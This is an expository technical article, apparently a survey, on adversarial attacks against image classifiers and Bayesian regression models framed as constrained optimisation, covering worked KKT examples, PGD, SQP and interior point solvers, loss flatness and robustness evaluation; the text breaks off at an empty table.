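# Projected gradient descent, sequential quadratic programming and interior point methods for adversarial attacks with non-convex objectives

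## Attacks on a model as constrained optimisation problems

An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to a machine learning model's input that makes the output wrong or moves it to a value the attacker wants. The model stays fixed, and the attacker can change only its input. The best-known attacks are on images. An attacker changes the pixel values of a correctly labelled photograph by amounts too small to see, and the network then labels it as something else. A malware author who edits a file until a detector classifies it as harmless is doing the same kind of search.

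Researchers attack their own models to measure their robustness, usually assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters and defences. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, call this "white-box" setting the most stringent condition for an evaluation. It lets the attacker compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input number. Gradients are most useful when the inputs vary continuously, as pixel values and sensor readings do. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that gradient methods work less well on text, which is discrete.

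Besides the model and the original input x, an attack needs a feasible set and an objective. The feasible set contains all the inputs the attacker may use. For images, it usually contains every x′ whose pixel values are valid (between 0 and 1, after scaling) and whose distance from x is at most a budget, ε. Common distances are ℓ₁, the sum of the absolute changes; ℓ₂, the Euclidean length of the change; and ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value change by up to eight of the 255 steps on the usual brightness scale. The objective is a number that the attacker tries to maximise or minimise. The attack is then a constrained optimisation problem, so the attacker can use methods developed for such problems over the past century.

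### The max-loss and min-radius forms

Two ways of writing the problem dominate the literature. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, call the first of them the max-loss form:

maximise ℓ(y, f(x′)) over x′, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here f is the model, y the true label, d the distance, n the number of pixel values and ℓ a loss, which grows as the model's output gets worse. The margin loss is the easiest to interpret. It is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the true class, so it is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded.

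An evaluator solves this problem for every test input. The robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly afterwards. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 images right and the attack causes it to misclassify 400 of those, its robust accuracy at that budget is 50%. Most published comparisons use this figure. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Of these, 98 are in a single category, which uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The leaderboard measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that the user does not need to tune.

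The min-radius form turns the question round and asks how small a change can be and still cause an error:

minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to maxᵢ≠ᵧ fᵢ(x′) ≥ fᵧ(x′) and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where fᵢ is the model's score for class i. The smallest distance is the robustness radius of that input. Nobody has to choose a budget in advance, and the radii of a whole test set give the robust accuracy at every budget at once: it is the share of inputs whose radius exceeds ε, if inputs that the model already gets wrong count as having radius zero.

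So the radius carries more information, and Liang and colleagues argue that robust accuracy at one preset budget is often a bad measure of robustness. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) adds that an attack may do well at one budget and poorly at another, so a ranking of attacks at a single ε may not hold at others. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% at a budget of 4/255 gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack, and it treats a failure at a smaller change as more severe.

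The min-radius form gives more information but is harder to solve. In the max-loss form, the network appears in the objective, and the feasible set is a simple shape for the common distances. In the min-radius form, the objective is simple but the network appears in the constraint, so the solver has to reach a complicated boundary before it has any answer. With a perfect solver, both forms would identify the same inputs as robust to a given budget. With real solvers the results often differ, so an evaluator can learn something by running both.

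Either form has a targeted version, in which the model must give one particular wrong answer. For example, in *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints*, Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2025) minimised the ℓ₁ distance to an image of a handwritten digit while requiring the network to assign at least 60% probability to a chosen wrong digit.

### Steering a prediction to a target

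Both forms depend on a clear line between right and wrong answers. A model that predicts a price or a dose has no such line, and an attacker may care about how confident the model is as well as about its best guess. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, treat this case. A Bayesian predictive model returns a probability distribution over possible outcomes y, and the attacker may want to move one summary of it, such as the mean, to a target G:

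minimise d(E[g(x′, y)], G) over x′ in the feasible set

E is the average over the model's predictive distribution, and g selects the quantity of interest. In their simplest experiment, the model is a linear regression with two inputs, and the attacker tries to bring its predicted mean to 3. A more ambitious attacker specifies a whole target distribution and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the target and the model's predictive distribution. This lets the attacker target the model's stated uncertainty.

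Success here is a matter of degree, measured by the remaining distance to the target, because there is no label to flip. The averages usually have no closed-form expression, so the attacker has to estimate the objective and its gradient from random samples, which affects the choice of solver.

All these problems can be written as minimising an objective subject to inequality constraints c(x) ≤ 0 and equality constraints h(x) = 0. Maximising a loss is equivalent to minimising its negative.

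### One attack solved by hand

A problem with two variables is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Let a model have two input numbers, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes an attacker makes to them, and suppose that the margin loss is

m(δ₁, δ₂) = 2δ₁² + δ₁ − δ₂² − 2

with an ℓ₂ budget of 1, so that δ₁² + δ₂² ≤ 1. (Limits on valid input values play no part in this example.) With no change at all m is −2 and the model is right. The attack succeeds if it finds a permitted change with m above zero.

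The gradient of m, the vector of its first derivatives, is (4δ₁ + 1, −2δ₂) and points in the direction of steepest increase. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has 4 and −2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so m curves upwards along δ₁ and downwards along δ₂. A smooth function is convex if its Hessian never has a negative eigenvalue, and for a convex objective over a convex feasible set, every local minimum is also a global one. The function to minimise here is −m, whose Hessian has an eigenvalue of −4. The problem is therefore non-convex, and a local optimum (a point better than all its feasible neighbours) need not be the global optimum (the best point in the feasible set).

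To deal with the budget, write it as c = δ₁² + δ₂² − 1 ≤ 0 and form the Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective with a weight λ, called the multiplier:

L = −m + λc

At a constrained local optimum, under mild regularity assumptions, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions hold. There are four of them:

- The gradient of the Lagrangian is zero: −(4δ₁ + 1) + 2λδ₁ = 0 and 2δ₂ + 2λδ₂ = 0.
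- The point is feasible: c ≤ 0.
- The multiplier is not negative: λ ≥ 0.
- The product λc is zero. Either the constraint is active, meaning that it holds with equality, or its multiplier is zero.

The second equation is 2δ₂(1 + λ) = 0, and since λ cannot be negative, δ₂ must be 0. If the constraint is inactive, then λ = 0 and the first equation gives δ₁ = −0.25. If it is active, δ₁ is 1 or −1, and the first equation gives the multiplier. The three points that satisfy all the conditions are therefore (−0.25, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

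| Point (δ₁, δ₂) | Multiplier λ | Margin loss m | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.5 | 1 | global maximum of m; the attack succeeds |
| (−1, 0) | 1.5 | −1 | local maximum of m; the attack fails |
| (−0.25, 0) | 0 | −2.125 | saddle point: m rises along δ₁ and falls along δ₂ |

A stationary point is any feasible point that satisfies the KKT conditions, and the table shows that this guarantees little. The multiplier at (1, 0) is the rate at which the best attainable m grows as the limit on δ₁² + δ₂² increases, so raising that limit from 1 to 1.02 adds about 0.05 to m.

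A solver that climbs the gradient in small steps from the unaltered input moves right and finds the error. If it starts anywhere with δ₁ below −0.25, it moves left and stops at (−1, 0), where the KKT conditions hold exactly but the model still gives the right answer. These starting points cover about a third of the disc, so an evaluator who drew one starting point at random would declare this input safe about one time in three.

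The min-radius form has the same problem. The smallest change that brings m up to zero is δ₁ ≈ 0.78, which is the robustness radius. A solver that searches on the left returns a radius of 1.28, which greatly overstates the model's robustness.

With two variables, we can list the stationary points and compare them. An image has anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of variables, and finding the global optimum of a non-convex function is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Practical attacks therefore rely on local solvers.

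### Why a weak attack overstates robustness

Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the model on the altered input and checking that the output is wrong. If an attack fails, either no permitted change causes an error or the solver failed to find one that does.

This makes the error in an evaluation one-sided. The true maximum loss over the feasible set is at least as high as the loss an attack reaches, so robust accuracy measured with an attack can only equal or exceed the true figure. The same is true of a radius from the min-radius form. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) set out the argument formally in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate of the error on new data, and a larger test set makes it more precise, but adversarial risk measured with a particular attack is biased downwards however large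 the test set is. They named the gap between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack.

Uesato and colleagues re-tested a CIFAR-10 defence that had kept 75% accuracy under its original evaluation, and their stronger attack reduced its accuracy to below 10%. Two years later, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. With a version of the ensemble that used slightly more computation, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in every case but one, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They traced many of the failures to ordinary optimisation problems, such as a badly chosen step size.

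Uesato and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 model trained on adversarial examples, and its robust accuracy of 47% barely changed. A high robust accuracy can therefore be real, but readers cannot tell from the number alone whether the model is strong or the attack was weak.

Standard packages have reduced the problem but not removed it. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result that any of them achieved on the same model. On CIFAR-10, the Auto-PGD attack scored 90.9% on this measure with one library's code and 26% with another's. The algorithm was nominally the same, and Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Liang and colleagues found that, on the images they examined, AutoAttack's default iteration limits mostly stopped its solvers before they reached their best values. Rando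 and colleagues judge that even robustness to small bounded changes remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour.

Better optimisation cannot fix an attack that has the wrong objective. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning (2025)* shows that when the loss is only an upper bound on classification error, an attack can maximise the loss exactly and still not fool the model. Liu and colleagues give an example with two altered images, in which the image with a cross-entropy loss of 1.057 fools the network but the image with a higher loss of 1.196 is still classified correctly.

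Certification methods compute an upper bound on the margin loss over the whole feasible set. If that bound is negative, no attack within the budget can succeed. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified figure, which is an underestimate, and the figure obtained from attacks, which is an overestimate. For large networks this interval can be wide, so most evaluations still depend on the quality of the attack.

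### Three families of solver

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly takes a step along the gradient and then moves to the nearest feasible point. It needs little computation per step, but it depends on that nearest point being easy to find.

Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) repeatedly approximates the problem with a simpler one that has a quadratic objective and linearised constraints. At each iteration, it solves this subproblem and steps towards the solution. SQP can handle constraints that are hard to project onto, but it must solve a subproblem at every step.

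An interior point method (IPM) keeps the inequality constraints strictly satisfied by adding a barrier term that grows without limit near the edge of the feasible set. It gradually weakens the barrier so that the search can approach the edge. Each step solves a linear system derived from the KKT conditions, which normally requires second derivatives.

All three are local methods, and any of them can end at the wrong point in the two-variable example.

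### From a penalty term to general solvers

The first attacks of this kind on deep networks used the min-radius form. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r, in ℓ₂ distance, that gave an image a chosen wrong label l while keeping its pixel values valid. A label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient, so they moved the requirement into the objective as a penalty:

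minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) over r, subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The constant c sets the trade-off between a small change to the input and a confident misclassification. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks (2016)* restates the method as a line search for the value of c that gives an adversarial example at minimum distance. For each c, Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem with L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates curvature from recent gradients. The version they used also respects upper and lower limits on each variable. They noted that the penalty method would be exact for convex losses but is only an approximation for neural networks, whose losses are non-convex.

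Their results showed that searching for a change to the image is far more effective than adding random noise. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changes found by the search with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the attacked networks' accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, but the networks still classified about half of them correctly.

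*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples (2014)* observed that training networks on adversarial examples had been impractical because constrained optimisation with L-BFGS was slow. The paper introduced the fast gradient sign method, which reduces the search to a single step that moves every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction given by the sign of the gradient.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, returned to multi-step attacks and based their approach on the max-loss form. They described robust training as a nested problem, in which an inner maximisation finds the worst permitted change to each input and an outer minimisation adjusts the network to withstand it. They used PGD for the inner problem. To compare its local optima, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and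 the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They allowed that isolated, much higher maxima might exist where such methods would not find them. Croce and Hein later found stronger attacks by adjusting the step size and the loss, showing that plain PGD often missed them. Liu and colleagues describe PGD and its descendant Auto-PGD as almost the universal benchmark.

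In *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021) attacked small MNIST networks with two general-purpose constrained solvers: CPLEX, which can prove that a solution is globally optimal, and Ipopt, a local interior point solver. On the smallest network, CPLEX found and proved the optimum for all 100 digits, which came from the training data. Its average objective was 1.79, and Ipopt's was 1.80. On the largest network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, CPLEX proved no solution optimal within its one-hour limit, and its average objective was 54.83, against 1.78 for Ipopt.

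Those Ipopt figures came from a reformulation that represented every unit of the network with extra variables and constraints. When Ipopt worked on the network directly, including its non-differentiable points, it found no solution in about 5% of cases, although solutions existed in all of them. An evaluator would have been wrong to treat any of these failures as a sign of robustness.

Two later lines of work address the obstacles this experiment exposed. In 2023 Liang and colleagues adapted PyGRANSO, an SQP solver that can handle objectives and constraints that are not differentiable everywhere, which made attacks possible under distances for which PGD has no projection. Parker and colleagues used only smooth networks and computed the derivatives on a graphics processor, which let Ipopt find a minimal change for an MNIST network with 274 million parameters in three seconds. Their images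 had only 784 pixels, and they left larger inputs to future work.

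## Examining the shape of the objective

A solver that works well on one attack can fail on another because their objectives have different shapes. An evaluator can check the relevant features before choosing a solver, and most of these checks need just a few gradient computations.

| Feature | Test | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Look for ReLU units, max operations and ℓ∞ distances; compare gradients at two points as they move closer together | Many general solvers assume continuous derivatives |
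| Curvature and its sign | Subtract the gradients at two points along a direction | With the wrong sign, a step based on second derivatives can go the wrong way |
| Flat regions | Count the zeros in the gradient; divide the model's scores by 10 or 100 and attack again | Without a gradient, a solver has no direction to follow |
| Number of optima | Start from many points and compare where the runs end | A single run may end at a poor optimum |
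| Convexity of the feasible set | Take two feasible points and check whether their midpoint is feasible | A non-convex set may have no unique nearest point to project onto |

### Why ReLU scores have a zero Hessian

Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. With one hidden layer, the network's scores are

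z = W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

For any input, some units are on and the rest are off. A small enough change to the input does not switch any of them, and while the pattern stays the same, the formula reduces to the linear function z = W̃x + b̃. Extra layers divide the input space into more regions, but the scores are still linear inside each one, so each score has a constant gradient and a zero Hessian there. At the borders between regions, the gradient jumps and the Hessian does not exist, but the borders have zero volume.

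The function |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) shows the difficulty in one dimension. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at x = 0, where all of its bending happens. Comparing gradients reveals the kink, because the slopes just left and right of zero differ by 2 however close together the two points are, whereas for a smooth function the difference would shrink to zero.

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived the Hessian of a score for a network of any depth:

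∇²zᵢ = Σ Bᵀ diag(F ⊙ σ″) B, summed over the hidden layers

For each layer, B holds the derivatives of the units' inputs with respect to the network's input, F holds the derivatives of the score with respect to the units' outputs, and σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function. ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Every term contains σ″. For a ReLU, σ″ is zero away from the kink, so the whole sum is zero. The sum does not vanish for other activations, and the largest absolute value of σ″ is about 0.77 for tanh, 0.10 for the sigmoid and 0.25 for softplus, a smooth approximation to the ReLU.

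Exact second derivatives are worth computing for a tanh or sigmoid network. For the margin loss of a ReLU network, they are zero within each linear region, so they add nothing, and a pure Newton step, which divides the gradient by the curvature, is undefined. Some recent models curve much more than a tanh network. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, tuned the activation function and found that robustness was best when its largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that high-curvature activations increase the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian.

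### Measuring curvature at the scale of the attack

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so its full Hessian has more than nine million entries. Solvers and tests usually need only the product of the Hessian H with some direction z, which two gradients of the loss ℓ can approximate:

Hz ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h

If z has length 1, its dot product with this vector gives the signed curvature along z. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) deliberately kept h finite. They pointed out that the exact Hessian of a ReLU network's scores is zero but describes only a tiny neighbourhood of the input. A step comparable in size to the attack's budget crosses many borders between linear regions, so the change in gradient reflects the curvature the attack will encounter.

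Using this method on 100 test images, they found that only a few eigenvalues were large, and that fine-tuning the network on adversarial examples greatly reduced them. On the original CIFAR-10 network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the one-step fast gradient sign method left 38.0% robust accuracy and 20 steps of PGD left 0.2%. After fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is nearly linear over the feasible set, one step achieves most of the reduction in accuracy that more steps would. A large gap in robust accuracy between one step and 20 is therefore a sign of curvature that takes little compute to check.

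Curvature also changes the estimated radius. Suppose the loss must rise by 1 to cause an error and its gradient has length 1. A linear model puts the boundary at distance 1. If the curvature along the gradient is 4, the loss rises by α + 2α² over a distance α, and the boundary is 0.5 away.

An attacker may be maximising or minimising the objective, so the sign of its curvature matters. The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of class probabilities that softmax computes from the scores. Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022) note in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* that this matrix never has a negative eigenvalue. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) extends the result to the input of a ReLU network by treating the network as linear around that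 input. The loss is therefore convex within one linear region. That would help with minimising it, but the attacker wants to maximise it, and a convex function reaches its maximum over a region at the edge.

Cheng and colleagues derived how curvature affects an attack that adds up m gradient steps of size α. If the pattern of active units stays fixed and the budget does not constrain the attack, the gradient component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ grows by a factor of (1 + αλ)ᵐ. With αλ = 0.1, twenty steps multiply it by 6.7, while a component with zero curvature does not grow. A long attack therefore turns towards the few directions of highest curvature. A fixed pattern is a strong assumption, but the formula matched the perturbations they measured on sixteen ReLU networks well. The loss may not be convex across regions with different activation patterns, because a ReLU unit with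 a negative output weight adds a concave term to the score.

### Cross-entropy, margin loss and flat regions

The main alternative to the margin loss is cross-entropy. For an input with true class y and scores zⱼ,

cross-entropy = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With only two classes, cross-entropy equals log(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin loss. It rises whenever m rises, so both losses have the same maximisers. With more classes, this need not hold. An input that the model classifies correctly can have a cross-entropy as high as ln K, where K is the number of classes, and a misclassified one can have a value as low as ln 2. For ten classes, a cross-entropy between 0.69 and 2.30 does not by itself show whether the attack has succeeded.

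An attacker can raise cross-entropy by spreading probability over several wrong classes without lifting any of them above the true class. For example, if the true class scores 0 and two wrong classes each score −0.1, the model is right and the cross-entropy is 1.03. If the wrong classes instead score 0.1 and −5, the model is wrong but the cross-entropy is only 0.75. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* constructs a two-input classifier in which the change (0, 0.8) maximises cross-entropy but leaves the label correct, while (0.8, 0.8)/√2, a change of the same length, maximises the margin and causes an error.

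The margin loss has its own drawback, a kink wherever the two highest-scoring wrong classes tie. An evaluator can avoid the kink by running a separate targeted attack for each wrong class, since each attack then optimizes the difference between two scores, which is as smooth as the network.

Flatness is a more common cause of failure. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the input is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ∇zᵢ

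When the model is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every coefficient is close to zero. The curvature also tends to zero, because diag(p) − ppᵀ does. A tiny gradient does not harm an ℓ∞ attack that uses only the sign of each entry, provided the signs are computed correctly. Rounding causes problems when it sets the gradient to zero or changes its direction.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, found where this happens. They defined confidence, k, as the true class's score minus the log-sum-exp of the other scores, a smooth version of their maximum. Standard code computes 1 + e⁻ᵏ, which the computer rounds to exactly 1 once e⁻ᵏ is too small. That happens at k ≈ 5.5 in 16-bit bfloat16, 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. A score of 9 for the true class and −9 for each of two others is enough to cross the 32-bit limit.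 Beyond that limit, the loss and the gradient for the true class are exactly zero, but the gradients for the other classes stay nonzero until k is about 88.

Barron and colleagues studied training, but an attack uses the same arithmetic. Past the limit, the computed direction still raises the scores of the wrong classes but no longer includes the component that lowers the true class's score. A solver that accepts or rejects steps by comparing loss values can't distinguish between them, because the values are all zero.

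Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, analysed how to keep the relative error small. They multiply all the scores by a factor c before computing cross-entropy. The important part of the gradient is then

c(1 − p₁)∇(z₂ − z₁)

where z₁ and z₂ are the highest and second-highest scores and p₁ is the top class's probability after scaling. The rounding error has a fixed upper limit for each number format, so the relative error is smallest when c(1 − p₁) is largest. If c is too small, the first factor is small; if c is too large, p₁ approaches 1 and the second factor vanishes. With two classes, the best choice makes the gap between the scaled scores about 1.28. With more classes it depends on all the scores, so their loss recomputes c at every step.

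They ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss. The table gives robust accuracy on three of their CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255, with AutoAttack's much longer evaluation for reference. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling the scores does not change it.

| Loss | Neural level sets | Uncovering limits (WRN-70-16) | MMA training |
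|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.12% | 67.96% | 47.69% |
| Margin loss | 40.07% | 66.70% | 48.66% |
| DLR | 45.10% | 66.78% | 48.69% |
| Rescaled cross-entropy | 40.12% | 65.95% | 47.05% |
| AutoAttack | 39.77% | 65.87% | 39.76% |

On the first model, the choice of loss alone accounts for 39 percentage points. Croce and Hein had already examined this defence and found that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant, which cannot change any of the model's decisions, was enough to make PGD effective. Division is therefore a useful test for flatness, because if robust accuracy falls after rescaling, the earlier figure was a numerical artefact.

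On the second model the losses differ by about two points. On the third, even the rescaled loss leaves robust accuracy seven points above AutoAttack's figure, so something other than rounding must be limiting PGD. The margin loss gave a weaker attack than cross-entropy in 12 of the 30 comparisons by Yu and colleagues, including all five MNIST models. Croce and Hein's averages over 43 models favour the margin loss more clearly. PGD with momentum left 54.84% robust accuracy with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. Because the results are mixed, an evaluator should run attacks with at least two losses and count an input as robust only if it withstands all of them.

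### Separate optima and the feasible set

The usual test for several optima is to restart the solver from random points. Distant optima can have almost equal losses, so it is best to compare the final inputs as well as the final losses. A small difference in loss matters little if both inputs fool the model, but near the decision boundary it can determine whether the attack succeeds.

Restarts can reveal several optima, but they cannot prove that there is only one, because in a ReLU network a better point may lie in a linear region that none of the runs entered. In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) searched the linear regions directly and found adversarial changes up to 9% smaller than those from the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack in 17 of 18 experiments.

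The feasible set of a standard max-loss attack is convex because it is the intersection of two convex sets, an ℓ₁, ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ ball and the set of valid pixel values. Liang and colleagues note that other distances often give complicated non-convex sets. The min-radius form usually has a non-convex set whatever the distance, because its feasible points are those that the model gets wrong. In the two-variable example of the previous section, the changes (1, 0) and (−1.5, 0) both cause an error, but their midpoint, (−0.25, 0), does not. A single failure of this midpoint test proves that the set is non-convex, but it is worth trying many pairs because some pairs in a non-convex set can pass.

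### A non-convex problem with a global solution

Solvers can find the global optimum of one important kind of non-convex problem, which is to minimise a quadratic function over a ball:

minimise q(x) = ½xᵀHx + cᵀx, subject to ‖x‖² ≤ 1

Optimisers call this the trust-region subproblem, because some algorithms solve one at every step to decide how far to trust a quadratic approximation. The problem can be non-convex, since H may have negative eigenvalues. Even so, a point that satisfies the KKT conditions is a global minimum if and only if the Hessian of the Lagrangian at its multiplier has no negative eigenvalue. *On globally solving nonconvex trust region subproblem via projected gradient method* (Song, Xia and Zheng, 2022) traces this result to work from the 1980s.

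One direction of the result is easy to prove. If the Hessian of the Lagrangian L has no negative eigenvalue, L is a convex quadratic, and a stationary point x* minimises it over the whole space. For any feasible x, the penalty term in L is zero or negative, so q(x) ≥ L(x) ≥ L(x*) = q(x*). The converse, that every global minimum satisfies this eigenvalue condition, is surprising.

The two-variable attack in the previous section is a problem of this kind. The function to minimise, −m, has a Hessian with −4 and 2 on its diagonal, and the budget constraint adds 2λ to both entries. At (1, 0) the multiplier λ is 2.5, so the entries become 1 and 7. Both are positive, so this point is the global optimum. At (−1, 0), where an unlucky run would stop, the multiplier is 1.5 and the first entry is −1, so the test rejects this point. The test also rejects the saddle point, where the multiplier is zero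 and the first entry remains −4.

The theory rests on the S-lemma. Let f and g be quadratic functions, and suppose that g is negative somewhere. If f(x) ≥ 0 at every point where g(x) ≤ 0, then some λ ≥ 0 makes f + λg non-negative everywhere. A single multiplier can therefore prove a lower bound on f over the whole ball. Strong duality follows, meaning that the highest lower bound a multiplier can give equals the minimum of f over the ball. Finding that multiplier is a convex problem. *Strong Duality for Generalized Trust Region Subproblem* (2014) extends the lemma to a quadratic constraint with both lower and upper limits.

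There are several ways to compute the global solution. If H has a negative eigenvalue, let λ₁ be its most negative one. Adding (λ₁/2)(1 − ‖x‖²) to q makes the objective convex without changing the optimal value. Plain projected gradient descent can work too. Song and colleagues distinguish an "easy case", in which c has a component along the directions of most negative curvature, from a "hard case", in which it has none. In the easy case, descent from the centre of the ball reaches the global minimum, but a random start may not. They ran 200 random starts on a two-variable problem, and a sizeable share ended at a saddle point. Their remedy doubles the number of variables:

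minimise ½xᵀHx + ½yᵀHy + cᵀx, subject to ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² ≤ 1

This problem may still be non-convex, but all its local minima are global, and descent from a random start finds one with probability 1. A short formula then recovers the solution to the original problem.

The guarantee depends on the shape of the feasible set as much as on the objective. In *A Constraints-aware Antagonistic Controller with Disturbance-adaptive Attacks*, Siyyal, Maestre and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who chooses a sequence of control inputs to maximise a convex quadratic cost, with upper and lower limits on each input. The problem is NP-hard, but an optimum lies at a corner of the feasible set, so they check every corner. With one control input, there are 8 corners when the attacker plans three steps ahead and 128 when the attacker plans seven. The feasible set for an ℓ∞ budget on a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷²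 corners, which is too many to check.

*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) relaxes the attack problem for polynomial classifiers under an ℓ∞ budget to a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices. If the relaxed optimum is negative, the input is certainly robust. Otherwise, randomised rounding turns the relaxed solution into a candidate attack, which may not be the best one.

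Pixel limits cause a similar difficulty under an ℓ₂ budget because they add linear constraints to the ball. *Trust-Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) proves strong duality with one such constraint if the most negative eigenvalue has at least two independent eigenvectors and some point lies strictly inside both constraints. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming*, propose a different sufficient condition for several linear constraints. In practice, it is simpler to find the global solution over the ball alone and check whether it respects the pixel limits. If it does, it is also the global solution with those limits.

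Singla and Feizi extended the multiplier test from quadratic objectives to smooth neural networks. They compute a lower bound on the eigenvalues of the score difference's Hessian that holds at every input. A multiplier large enough to offset this bound makes the Lagrangian convex, and if the minimiser lies on the edge of the ℓ₂ ball, no better attack exists in the ball. A corresponding test for the min-radius form found provably closest adversarial examples in 44% of cases on a two-layer MNIST network, 23% on a three-layer network and 20% on a four-layer one. For deep networks trained without a curvature penalty, the bound can be too loose to be useful.

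### Attacking a Bayesian linear regression

Bayesian linear regression is simple enough to have formulas for the attack objective, but one natural attack on it has a non-convex objective. The model predicts y as a weighted sum of the inputs (covariates) plus noise. It has a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single estimate. Let μₙ be the mean of the weights after training, V their covariance matrix and σ² the variance of the noise.

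If the attacker only wants to move the predicted mean μₙᵀx′ to a value y*, the objective |μₙᵀx′ − y*| is convex, and Arce and colleagues give the exact solution. Under an ℓ₂ budget, the attacker moves the input along μₙ until the mean reaches y* or the budget runs out. Under an ℓ∞ budget, every covariate moves by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its weight in μₙ.

An attacker who wants to control the whole predictive distribution has a harder problem. If the noise variance is known and the weights have a normal prior, the prediction at x′ is normal with mean μₙᵀx′ and variance s(x′) = x′ᵀVx′ + σ². For a normal target with mean μ_A and variance σ_A², the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the prediction is

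½ ln(s(x′)/σ_A²) + [σ_A² + (μ_A − μₙᵀx′)²] / [2s(x′)] − ½

The middle term is a quotient of two quadratics in the input and is generally non-convex. Arce and colleagues conclude that such problems need constrained non-convex methods. They name PGD, sequential quadratic programming and interior point methods as candidates but do not compare them. If the noise variance is also unknown, the prediction follows a Student's t-distribution and the divergence has no closed form.

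An objective that contains a quotient can sometimes be solved globally. *Exactness in SDP relaxations of QCQPs* (2021) shows that a semidefinite relaxation gives the exact minimum for some ratios of quadratics over an ellipsoid. That result does not cover the divergence, because the divergence also contains a logarithm of the denominator.

### The running example

A version of the problem with one covariate, u, has a known answer, so we can use it to compare the solvers. The weight has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance is 1, so the prediction has mean 0 and variance v = 1 + u². The clean input is u = 0.5, where v = 1.25. The attacker wants to make the model much less certain, so that its prediction matches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 5. The budget is 1, so u must lie between −0.5 and 1.5.

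With these numbers the divergence and its first two derivatives are

J(u) = ½[ln(v/5) + 5/v − 1]

J′(u) = u(v − 5)/v²

J″(u) = (−u⁴ + 15u² − 4)/v³

| u | Variance v | J | J′ | J″ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
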